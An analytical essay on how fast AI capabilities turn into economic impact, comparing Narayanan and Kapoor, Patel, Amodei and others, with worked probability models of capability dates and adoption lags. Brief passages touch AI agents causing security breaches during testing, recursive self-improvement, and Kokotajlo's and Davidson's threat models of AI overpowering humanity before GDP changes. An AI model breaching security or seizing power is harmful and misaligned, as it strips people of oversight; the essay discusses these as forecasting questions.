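Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each step. A large language model is a method, and a code editor that uses one is a product. Adoption begins when individuals make simple apps with the editor. In the last step, which he calls adaptation, software might be personalised for each user, which would require software companies to work quite differently.

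Good methods may not lead to useful products. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the essay, gives one reason: the tasks that are easiest to benchmark tend to be least like the complicated work professionals do.

People may also ignore a product they already have. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. OpenAI removed much of the gap between access and use by changing one product, so the example is poor evidence that people take decades to use what they have.

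Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. They infer that curious people tried it first and growth then slowed. But the slowdown didn't last, and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

### The remote worker

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks that companies would need very little reorganisation to use a capable enough AI. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that America's largest companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because managers are stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for producing his own show. That December, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called the slow-diffusion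 explanation "cope", an excuse for models that can't do the job.

Patel compares adopting AI to hiring. A firm already has a place for a remote worker, and an AI that could do the whole job could fill it. It could read the firm's messages and files in minutes. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but they could copy a model that had already done the job well. Patel also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy at once. Firms hire people all the time despite the difficulty of choosing well, so Patel thinks they would eagerly buy AI labour if it were as good as human labour.

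He illustrates what is missing with a biologist he met at dinner, who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the table said that a model could easily learn this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and while a person learns such small tasks on the job, nobody would pay to train a model for every one of them in every laboratory.

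Patel infers from slow adoption that capability is lacking. The strength of this inference depends on how likely slow adoption would be if AI *were* capable. Call that probability $q$. Suppose that we start by thinking it equally likely that AI is capable or not, and that incapable AI would certainly spread slowly. After we observe slow adoption, the probability that AI is capable is

$$P=\frac{0.5\,q}{0.5\,q+0.5}=\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

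$P$ falls to 17 per cent if $q$ is 20 per cent, as someone who agrees with Patel might say, but only to 44 per cent if $q$ is 80 per cent, as someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might say. These numbers are invented. Slow adoption can't settle the disagreement, because the two sides already disagree about what it means.

Patel's other test is revenue. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies earned about ten thousand times less than firms would pay for AI as capable as knowledge workers. That gap seems too large. His later estimate of all human wages, more than $50 trillion a year, is about 1,600 times the $30.4 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning at the end of 2025. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning $105 billion, which brought the ratio below 500. Patel had expected AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions by 2030 without having automated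 all knowledge work, and revenue is growing faster than that forecast required.

Revenue is also an unreliable sign of capability because competition can push the price of AI work far below what people would be paid to do it. If AI did work that would cost $1 trillion in wages, and its makers charged a twentieth of that, their revenue would be only $50 billion.

The comparison with a new employee is also weak because new employees learn things that nobody wrote down, such as which customer to telephone before sending a bill. An AI can't get this *tacit knowledge* by reading files. Patel accepts this, but he counts learning on the job as a missing capability, which may take another five to ten years to reach human level. Narayanan and Kapoor could call the same gap a barrier to adoption. The classification affects a forecast because an AI company can give a new capability to all its customers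 at once, whereas each firm has to reorganise itself.

*Liability* is another difference. The law already has rules for employees. A doctor, for example, holds a licence, and a patient harmed by the doctor's mistake knows whom to sue. A firm that gives an AI the same job has to find a person who will answer for its errors, and that person may want to check everything it does.

Firms may also have good reason to trust a thousand copies of one model less than they would trust a thousand people. Suppose each of a thousand employees independently has a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake. About ten will make it, and the chance that more than thirty do is below one in a million. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that causes the same mistake, there is a 1 per cent chance that all thousand copies make it. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but the firm could survive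 ten more easily than a thousand.

### How fast firms can change

Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that a technology spreads as fast as people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models. Better AI models do not necessarily speed this up. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, though everyone can see the problems caused by the delay in replacing it.

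Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that such delays are real but thinks they will be short. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that AI would spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer can start using it straight away, but large companies adopt it many months after start-ups do because they must first get it past their lawyers and security staff and then set it up for everyone.

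Amodei's main evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He expected growth to slow, perhaps in 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, and revenue is a poor guide to how many firms use its product.

Amodei's spending suggests that he is less sure of the timing than of the direction. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports his warning that an AI company could go bankrupt if its growth forecast is off by one year. Anthropic loses sales if it buys too little computing power, so its caution is better evidence of what Amodei believes than his praise for the product, though it isn't evidence that he is right. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary on the interview, OpenAI and Anthropic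 probably keep their revenue projections low on purpose, to be sure of beating them.

On another podcast, Cheeky Pint, Amodei said that banks and insurers could do far more with AI even if the models stopped improving, because people at large companies don't know the technology. He therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that firms aren't yet using all that the models can do, but he disagrees about how long this will last.

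| | Narayanan and Kapoor | Patel | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why firms don't use AI more | Products, habits and institutions change slowly | Models can't learn on the job as people do | Large firms need time to approve it and set it up |
| What happens once AI can do a remote worker's job | Effects still take decades | Firms adopt it very quickly | Firms adopt it faster than any earlier technology, after some delay |
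| When that will be | No date | Within a decade or two of 2025 | 90 per cent likely by about 2035 |

Amodei's forecasts about programming show how easily people confuse what AI can do with its effects. In 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and some listeners thought he meant that firms would need 90 per cent fewer programmers. He told Patel that the two claims were "worlds apart". AI might write all the code while people still did the testing and set up the computers, he said. If it took over those tasks too, programmers could manage the AI or do work that doesn't exist yet. He thought the original forecast had come true at Anthropic and among many of its customers. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote "over 80 per cent" of its merged code in May 2026, so his assessment may be a little generous.

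Firms might adopt AI sooner if it could build its own complements, the other things a firm needs in place to use it. Amodei gave the example of an old program that checks code before release and has to be rewritten before a firm can use his company's agent. The agent can rewrite the program, though somebody still has to tell it to. AI could also write training material and fill in compliance forms. But intelligence alone can't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, or lay a power cable. These physical bottlenecks are the strongest objection to the idea that AI will remove the obstacles to its own adoption, because they remain even if firms trust it completely.

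Still, past adoption lags could be a poor guide if AI helps to put its own complements in place. Suppose that an AI system from 2026 would take twelve years to change an industry, while a more capable one from 2030 would take five because it could do most of the setup itself. The later system would change the industry in 2035, three years before the earlier one would have. The effects of several generations of AI might then arrive close together after a long period of little change.

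Narayanan and Kapoor find that the work AI speeds up is often not the bottleneck, because earlier technologies had already made it quick. In law, competition can also cancel the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce twice as many documents, neither is more likely to win, and the judge has more to read.

Some people who expect slow growth do not have a low opinion of the models. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* offers an explicit guess that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After thirty years, that would make the economy about 16 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Most people would welcome this, but it would be a much smaller change than the industrial revolution.

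### Where mistakes are dangerous

Many systems in safety-critical fields still use decades-old statistical methods, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Basis Point Insight's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. One of their examples is a program from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

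Surveys can overstate how heavily such fields rely on AI. Most American doctors say they use it, but this includes having it transcribe their notes. In 2024 about 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Models have improved much since then, so the present figure may be much higher. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop doctors from handing over their decisions to AI.

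Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton advised against training them. Prospect takes this as support for the view that AI is a normal technology. It does support the claim that AI affects jobs slowly, but the clinic adopted AI eagerly, which is evidence against the premise that safety-critical users are slow to adopt it.

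This premise also covers only part of the economy. Marketing plans don't need a regulator's approval, and programmers don't need a licence to use a coding agent. AI could have enormous effects through work where mistakes are easy to correct, even if hospitals and courts hardly changed.

### Ding and the importance of skills

The historical premise draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which compares what different countries gained from *general-purpose technologies*, those that many industries can use, such as electricity and computers. Ding concluded that countries grow more by spreading such a technology through the whole economy than by leading the newest industry (Wellisz, 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book).

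Ding thinks histories of the industrial revolution pay too much attention to cotton, the fast-growing new industry of the time. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he said Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because iron machinery and mechanisation spread gradually through all its industries.

Japan is Ding's example of a country that led in technology without getting the full benefit. In the 1980s it excelled at semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms put computers to wider use. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding attributes this to the United States' broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists. Japan also suffered a severe financial crash around 1990, so skills can't be the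 whole explanation.

These comparisons are better evidence about which country gains most than about how long the gains take. One country could gain more than another through better training whether a technology took five years to spread or fifty. The evidence for long lags comes from other histories, and Comin and Hobijn found that these lags had shortened over time.

AI may also weaken the link between skills and adoption, because it can supply some of the skills itself. A small manufacturer with no programmers can ask a coding agent to write the software it needs. Someone at the firm must still know what to ask for and notice when the result is wrong, but learning this may take weeks, while training a software engineer takes years. The earlier technologies Ding studied could do little to teach people how to use them.

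*AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They describe the core of their view as the claim that a long chain of causes lies between a capability and its effects, and they admit that many readers find this almost tautological. But someone could accept that claim and still expect the whole chain to take five years. To support a forecast of decades, Narayanan and Kapoor need evidence about how long each step will take for AI, and older technologies supply only some of it.

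### AI research inside a few laboratories

The premises about adoption matter much less if AI has its largest effects through a few users. AI research is the most obvious case, because a small number of laboratories do most of the leading work, their researchers know the tools well, and they can start using a new model before anyone else can buy it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic produced the index itself, using its own models to make the ratings, so it warrants some caution. If it is roughly right, one organisation let a new technology lead about a quarter of its most skilled work within six months, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reorganisation takes decades.

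Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. The two findings are compatible, because even if Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35 per cent faster. Claude's share of the work measures use, and a forecaster who treats it as a measure of progress will expect too much.

Automating research would matter most if it created a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the work of making still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues took up such feedback loops in a paper that September. A simple model shows why people disagree so much about them. Suppose that each doubling of AI's capability makes research $s$ times as fast, but also uses up the easier ideas, so that the next doubling needs $h$ times as much work. If the first doubling takes time $d$, the later ones take

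$$d\left(\frac{h}{s}\right),\quad d\left(\frac{h}{s}\right)^2,\quad d\left(\frac{h}{s}\right)^3,\ \ldots$$

If $d$ is 12 months, $s$ is 1.5 and $h$ is 1.3, the next two doublings take 10.4 and 9 months, and in the model the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds $12/(1-1.3/1.5)$, or 90 months. If $s$ is 1.3 and $h$ is 1.5 instead, the next two take 13.8 and 16 months, and progress keeps slowing. All these values are invented. In practice, laboratories would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments long before the number of doublings became infinite.

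Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that such a loop, which AI researchers call *recursive self-improvement*, would produce superintelligence. They argue that the important limits on building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI itself, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

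Patel has a different reason for doubting that automated research is close. AI companies pay for elaborate exercises that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, and he thinks they wouldn't bother if an automated researcher were about to make the exercises unnecessary. This is weak evidence, because a company that expected to have such a researcher in three years would still need something to sell until then. His better argument is that a system that can't learn as a child does seems unlikely to solve a problem that has defeated human researchers for most of a century.

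### When GDP is a late sign

Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks come when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Yet in 2026 AI agents caused real security breaches during testing, so a laboratory can do harm with a system before releasing it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, made a broader argument of this kind in 2020. He was interested in the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that it could come years before the economy starts to grow faster. Both events would follow from advances in AI, but possibly from different advances and after different lags:

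$$T_{\text{growth}}=T_1+L_1,\qquad T_{\text{no return}}=T_2+L_2.$$

Anyone who expects the two dates to be close together has to explain why both the capabilities and the lags should be similar. Kokotajlo thinks they could differ in many ways. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction could afford one as its chief strategist. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, in which case those systems could affect the balance of power without increasing trade.

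Kokotajlo's historical example in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans, but world output didn't begin to grow much faster until around 1850. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that growth was already speeding up by 1700. One pointed out that the world's population was growing by 0.18 per cent a year by then, twice the earlier rate. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but thought most of his argument still worked.

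The example shows that power can change hands before growth takes off, but it is weaker evidence that this happens quickly. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, but European powers took about two centuries to reach the position they held in 1700. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and he allows that the point of no return might come years after growth speeds up.

Kokotajlo's record gives another reason for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor judge the predictions about technology in his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, "eerily accurate" but say that those about social effects mostly got the direction wrong. They are his opponents in this debate, but he conceded the point in a discussion with one of them. Forecasts of how AI might lead to a point of no return concern social and political effects, so his success in predicting the technology doesn't tell us much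 about how reliable they are.

### Observations that would favour each side

Firms may not use AI more because it can't do enough of the work, or because they are slow to reorganise around it. The most useful evidence would separate these two explanations, and comparing new firms with old ones could provide it. New firms have few habits to change and no old software to replace. If they gain far more from the same model than established competitors do, slow reorganisation is probably the obstacle. If neither group gains much, the model probably can't do enough of the work.

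Patel raised some evidence of this sort with Amodei in February 2026. He said people had started many software projects from scratch with coding agents, but he saw no large increase in new software. This fits his view that the models lack something, though the difficulty could also be finding customers. The comparison would be cleaner between firms of similar size in the same industry.

| Observation | View it would favour |
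|---|---|
| Firms built around AI do no better than older rivals | Capability is still lacking, as Patel thinks |
| Firms built around AI do much better, and older firms take many years to catch up | Reorganisation is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor think |
| Large firms come to rely on each new kind of AI within a year or two | Adoption is fast but not instant, as Amodei thinks |
| Hospitals let AI make final decisions soon after good trial results | Liability and trust matter less than Narayanan and Kapoor think |
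| Outside evaluators find that a laboratory's pace of progress has doubled and stayed there | Automated research can have large effects without broad adoption |
| AI shifts military or political power while economic growth is ordinary | GDP is a late sign, as Kokotajlo thinks |

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. The best systems have probably already caught up with superforecasters, so a modest improvement could soon prove this prediction wrong. But the prediction is about capability, and even if it is wrong, they could still be right that AI's effects will come slowly.

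They also plan to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that reports when agents become capable enough to have large effects in a particular field. If agents reach that point and the field hardly changes for ten years, the slow view will have much better support than it has now. Large changes within a year or two would count heavily against it.

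## How to turn a capability forecast into an impact forecast

A forecaster who is unsure whether AI's effects will follow its capabilities by two years or by twenty can assign a probability to each lag, do the same for each possible capability date, and combine the two distributions.

Suppose a capability arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2040, with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent, and a stated impact follows 2, 8 or 20 years later, with the same probabilities. (These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI.) The lag from capability to impact includes both the adoption lag and the effect lag. If the lag doesn't depend on the capability date, the probability of each combination of date and lag is the product of their probabilities.

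| Capability arrives | Impact after 2 years (30%) | After 8 years (40%) | After 20 years (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (30%) | 2030 (9%) | 2036 (12%) | 2048 (9%) |
| 2032 (40%) | 2034 (12%) | 2040 (16%) | 2052 (12%) |
| 2040 (30%) | 2042 (9%) | 2048 (12%) | 2060 (9%) |

The chance of the capability arriving by 2035 is 70 per cent, but the chance of the impact by then is only 21 per cent. That is the sum of the probabilities of the two combinations, out of nine, in which the impact arrives by 2035. The chance of impact rises to 49 per cent by 2040 and 58 per cent by 2042, so the median impact date is 2042.

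In general, if $c$ is the capability date and $L$ the lag,

$$P(\text{impact by year } y)=\sum_c P(c)\,P(L\le y-c \mid c).$$

The last term is the chance that the lag is short enough, *given* that capability arrived in year $c$. The lag can therefore depend on the arrival date, which can change the answer a great deal.

### When the date and the lag are linked

The next table keeps the same dates, lags and probabilities, and changes only how they go together.

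| Link between date and lag | Chance of impact by 2035 | Median | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 2042 | 8.6 |
| Early capability goes with short lags | 30% | 2040 | 11.9 |
| Early capability goes with long lags | 0% | 2042 | 3.4 |

The mean is 2043 in every row and the median hardly moves, so a single central date does not show the effect of the link. But the link determines whether an impact by 2035 is a serious possibility. No link could raise the chance above 30 per cent, because only the two-year lag is short enough to allow that.

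If a capability arrives early, the lag between capability and impact could also be short, because fast progress might cause both. If a capability arrives in 2028, for example, systems will probably be much better and easier to put to work by 2030. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) points out that better AI may also speed up its own deployment.

The lag could plausibly be shorter instead if capability arrives later, because many complements take a fixed amount of calendar time. By 2040 firms would have had years of practice with weaker systems, and courts and power companies would have had longer to prepare. Suppose the complements will be ready in 2042 whatever AI can do by then. The lag is then 14 years if capability arrives in 2028, 10 years if it arrives in 2032 and 2 years if it arrives in 2040, so news about capability doesn't change the impact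 date.

Waiting for complements can't fully explain the last row, though, where capability in 2028 leads to impact in 2048 and capability in 2040 leads to impact in 2042. For an early arrival to *delay* the impact, something would have to go wrong, such as an accident that leads governments to ban the technology. The zero is therefore a limit on what the link could do, and few people would forecast it.

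### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. He measured progress by *effective compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training a system, adjusted for the quality of the software:

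$$\text{effective compute}=\text{software quality}\times\text{calculations per dollar}\times\text{dollars spent}.$$

Davidson guessed that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. If human investment alone made effective compute grow about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take roughly eight years. His full model, which also included AI's contribution to research and economic growth, shortened this to five years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs. The median time from 20 per cent to full automation was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043.

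The model also calculates world output. Five years before full automation in the median simulation, output was doubling every 8.4 years; one year before, it was doubling every 0.7 years. These figures are not full impact forecasts, because the model assumes that people deploy AI as soon as it is developed ($L$ is zero in the terms of the example). Davidson warns that this assumption probably makes the growth rates too high. He used his judgement to allow for deployment and other delays, lengthening his own estimates by about 30 per cent. He generally expected AI's impact to build up more slowly than its capabilities, though AI well beyond human ability might remove the delays.

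A second set of simulations gives some support to the idea that if change comes earlier, it will also be faster. When Davidson greatly reduced the computing needed for full automation, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median time from 20 to 100 per cent fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. But the 20 and 100 per cent levels describe what AI can do, so this doesn't show that firms would adopt it any faster.

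The model's other weak point is its assumption that the methods of 2020 could have achieved full automation with enough computing power. It also leaves out training data. Its starting values are out of date. Davidson put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion, a range that OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed by August 2026.

### GATE

Epoch AI, which had programmed Davidson's model, later built *GATE* (2025), which models the economy in more detail. It has three linked modules. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into a share of tasks automated and a number of "digital workers", and the third turns those into output and consumption. Part of the output is then invested in more AI, so impact feeds back into capability. A forecast that simply adds a lag to a capability date can't represent this feedback.

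Users choose the inputs, such as the computing power needed for full automation, the returns to research, and how much the remaining human tasks hold back the automated ones. The model then projects output, investment and automation over time. In an optional setting, investors are unsure how much computing power is needed for automation and revise their beliefs as they see results. This uncertainty would probably make them invest less at first, which would slow automation.

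GATE includes some delay because it costs more to expand the stock of computers or other capital quickly. It treats workers much more crudely, since those whose tasks AI takes over either move to other tasks at once or never work again. Regulation causes no delay. A single planner makes every investment for the good of the average consumer, so there are no prices, wages or competing companies.

These omissions could bias GATE's results in different directions. Epoch AI acknowledges that leaving out training data could make automation arrive too early in the model. Leaving out AI's contribution to research in other fields could make growth too slow. Many of the inputs also have little evidence behind them. GATE is most useful for seeing which assumptions matter, and a forecaster who wants a date from it would still have to add the time that firms and regulators take.

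### Asking for effects at a given capability

Another approach is to ask people directly for the second half of the forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and several economists, surveyed four groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

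They described three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, and respondents were asked to keep in mind that adoption might lag behind capability. Each respondent gave a probability for every scenario, a forecast of the economy *if* that scenario happened, and an overall forecast. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts.

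| Economists' forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario (%) | 38.6 | 47.4 | 14.0 | |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 (%) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 (%) | 8.0 | 12.9 | 24.2 | 10.1 |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 (%) | 25.0 | 44.7 | 62.0 | 40.0 |
| Yearly growth of labour productivity by 2050 (%) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

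The growth forecasts fit together. Weighting the three scenarios by their probabilities gives $0.386\times2.0+0.474\times2.6+0.140\times3.3\approx2.5$ per cent, the same as the overall forecast. (This is only a rough check, because medians don't combine exactly.)

The rows on working hours show how far the economists expect adoption to lag behind a given capability. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, they expect it to assist with only a quarter of working hours that year and 62 per cent in 2050.

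None of the groups came close to forecasting the tenfold rise in growth that some definitions of transformative AI require. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected GDP to be growing by 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, and the AI specialists expected 5.3 per cent. The economists most often explained their view that even very capable AI would raise growth only modestly by saying that technologies spread late and unevenly, and they compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. A single date for transformative AI would not have revealed any of these reasons. An economist who says "not before 2050" may doubt that the capability will arrive, or may expect it by 2030 but doubt that it will change growth much, and it would take different evidence to change each of these views.

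Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. About 84 per cent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 per cent from disagreement about growth within a scenario, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. They conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects, whereas the economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that they disagreed mostly about AI itself.

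That conclusion depends on the economists' belief that capability matters little for growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. If one economist gives it 6.7 per cent and another gives it 20 per cent, but both expect growth of 3.3 per cent in the rapid scenario and 2.3 per cent otherwise, their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.13 percentage points. If both instead expected growth of 20 per cent in the rapid scenario, their forecasts would differ by 2.4 points. Among people who expect explosive growth, Cunningham could well be right.

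The scenarios also bundle software with robots, and the rapid one has no upper limit, so respondents may have imagined quite different machines. Only about 3 per cent of the experts invited completed the survey. Between 11 and 21 per cent of the economists, depending on the question, gave answers that could not be combined into a consistent set of probabilities. The survey pages displayed past data prominently, which may have pulled the forecasts towards historical rates.

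### Stating and updating a forecast by stage

A forecast that keeps the stages apart might read: "There is a 70 per cent chance that by the end of 2035 somebody will sell a system that passes this test at this price. Once it is on sale, there is a 70 per cent chance that within eight years American output per hour will be growing by at least 4 per cent a year, averaged over five years." This forecast gives each stage a resolution criterion and the lag a separate probability. A reader could score the capability claim at the end of 2035 without waiting for the productivity result.

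Misreading the criterion can still make the impact forecast wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, describes the AI Impacts date of 2116 for full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey had asked only about feasibility. A reader who trusted the report's description might mistake the survey's 69-year gap for an adoption lag and add it to a capability date.

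New evidence should change only the part of the forecast that it bears on. In the example, suppose that a striking benchmark result raises the probability of capability in 2028 to 50 per cent, and leaves 30 per cent for 2032 and 20 for 2040. The chance of capability by 2035 rises from 70 to 80 per cent, but if the lag does not depend on the date of capability, the chance of impact by 2035 rises only from 21 to 24 per cent. Now suppose instead that a survey shows that firms are coming to rely on new systems quickly, which raises the probability of a two-year lag to 50 per cent, and leaves 30 per cent for eight years and 20 for twenty. The chance of capability by 2035 stays at 70 per cent, but the chance of impact by then rises from 21 to 35 per cent.

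If the capability date and the lag are linked, forecasters should hold fixed the lag *for each capability date*. If early capability tends to come with short lags, the same benchmark result would raise the chance of impact by 2035 from 30 to 50 per cent, because it also makes a short lag more likely.

A survey of firms also needs some interpretation before forecasters use it to revise the lag. It measures how quickly firms are adopting the AI they can buy now, but the forecast may concern a system that doesn't exist yet. If firms are slow because today's systems make too many mistakes, the survey is weak evidence of how fast they would adopt better ones.

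Forecasting the stages separately also helps when the impact has not appeared. If it has not occurred by the end of 2035, the probability that the capability has nevertheless arrived is, with no link, $0.49/0.79$, or 62 per cent. Someone who had forecast only an impact date might take its absence as a sign that AI had failed, but checking the capability directly would be much more informative.

Different decisions also depend on different stages. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can respond to effects seen in the labour market. A government would probably act too late if it waited for GDP to change before checking whether a model could help attackers. But judging by the record so far, retraining radiologists as soon as a program did well on scans would have been far too early.

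### False precision and double counting

The figure of 21 per cent looks more exact than it is. It rests on several guesses, and a different assumption about how the date and the lag are related could put it anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent. But a forecaster who simply says "2042" has made the same guesses without showing them. Reporting the range, or saying "about a fifth, and at most 30 per cent", solves most of the problem.

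The objection is stronger against splitting a forecast into many stages. If a forecaster divides the lag into five steps and adds an unneeded year to each out of caution, the total is five years too long. The historical record also has more evidence about whole lags than about their parts, so a forecaster who guesses at each part may be ignoring the better evidence. It seems sensible to separate two stages only when different evidence bears on them, and then to compare the total with how long earlier technologies took.

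Double counting is a more practical danger, because definitions of capability often include some of the delay. When Davidson writes that AI could "readily" perform a task, he means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to it and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. A forecaster who adds a lag to his date counts this adaptation twice if the lag also covers it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system to be on sale, so a forecaster who adds a lag measured from a laboratory demonstration could make the same mistake.

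Even a small overlap between the capability dates and the lags can change the forecast. Suppose that the dates in the example already include two years of product development, and that the lags include the same two years. The correct lags are then 0, 6 and 18 years. If date and lag are independent, this correction raises the chance of impact by 2035 from 21 to 33 per cent and moves the median from 2042 to 2040.

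Adoption before the capability date causes a similar error. Firms that already use weaker systems will have done some of the reorganising by the time a better one arrives, so a lag taken from a technology that started from nothing will be too long. Davidson thought deployment delays could even reverse the expected order, with AI becoming capable of overpowering humanity before it was adding $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Effects like that need few users, so adding the lag for broad adoption to the capability date would forecast them dangerously late.
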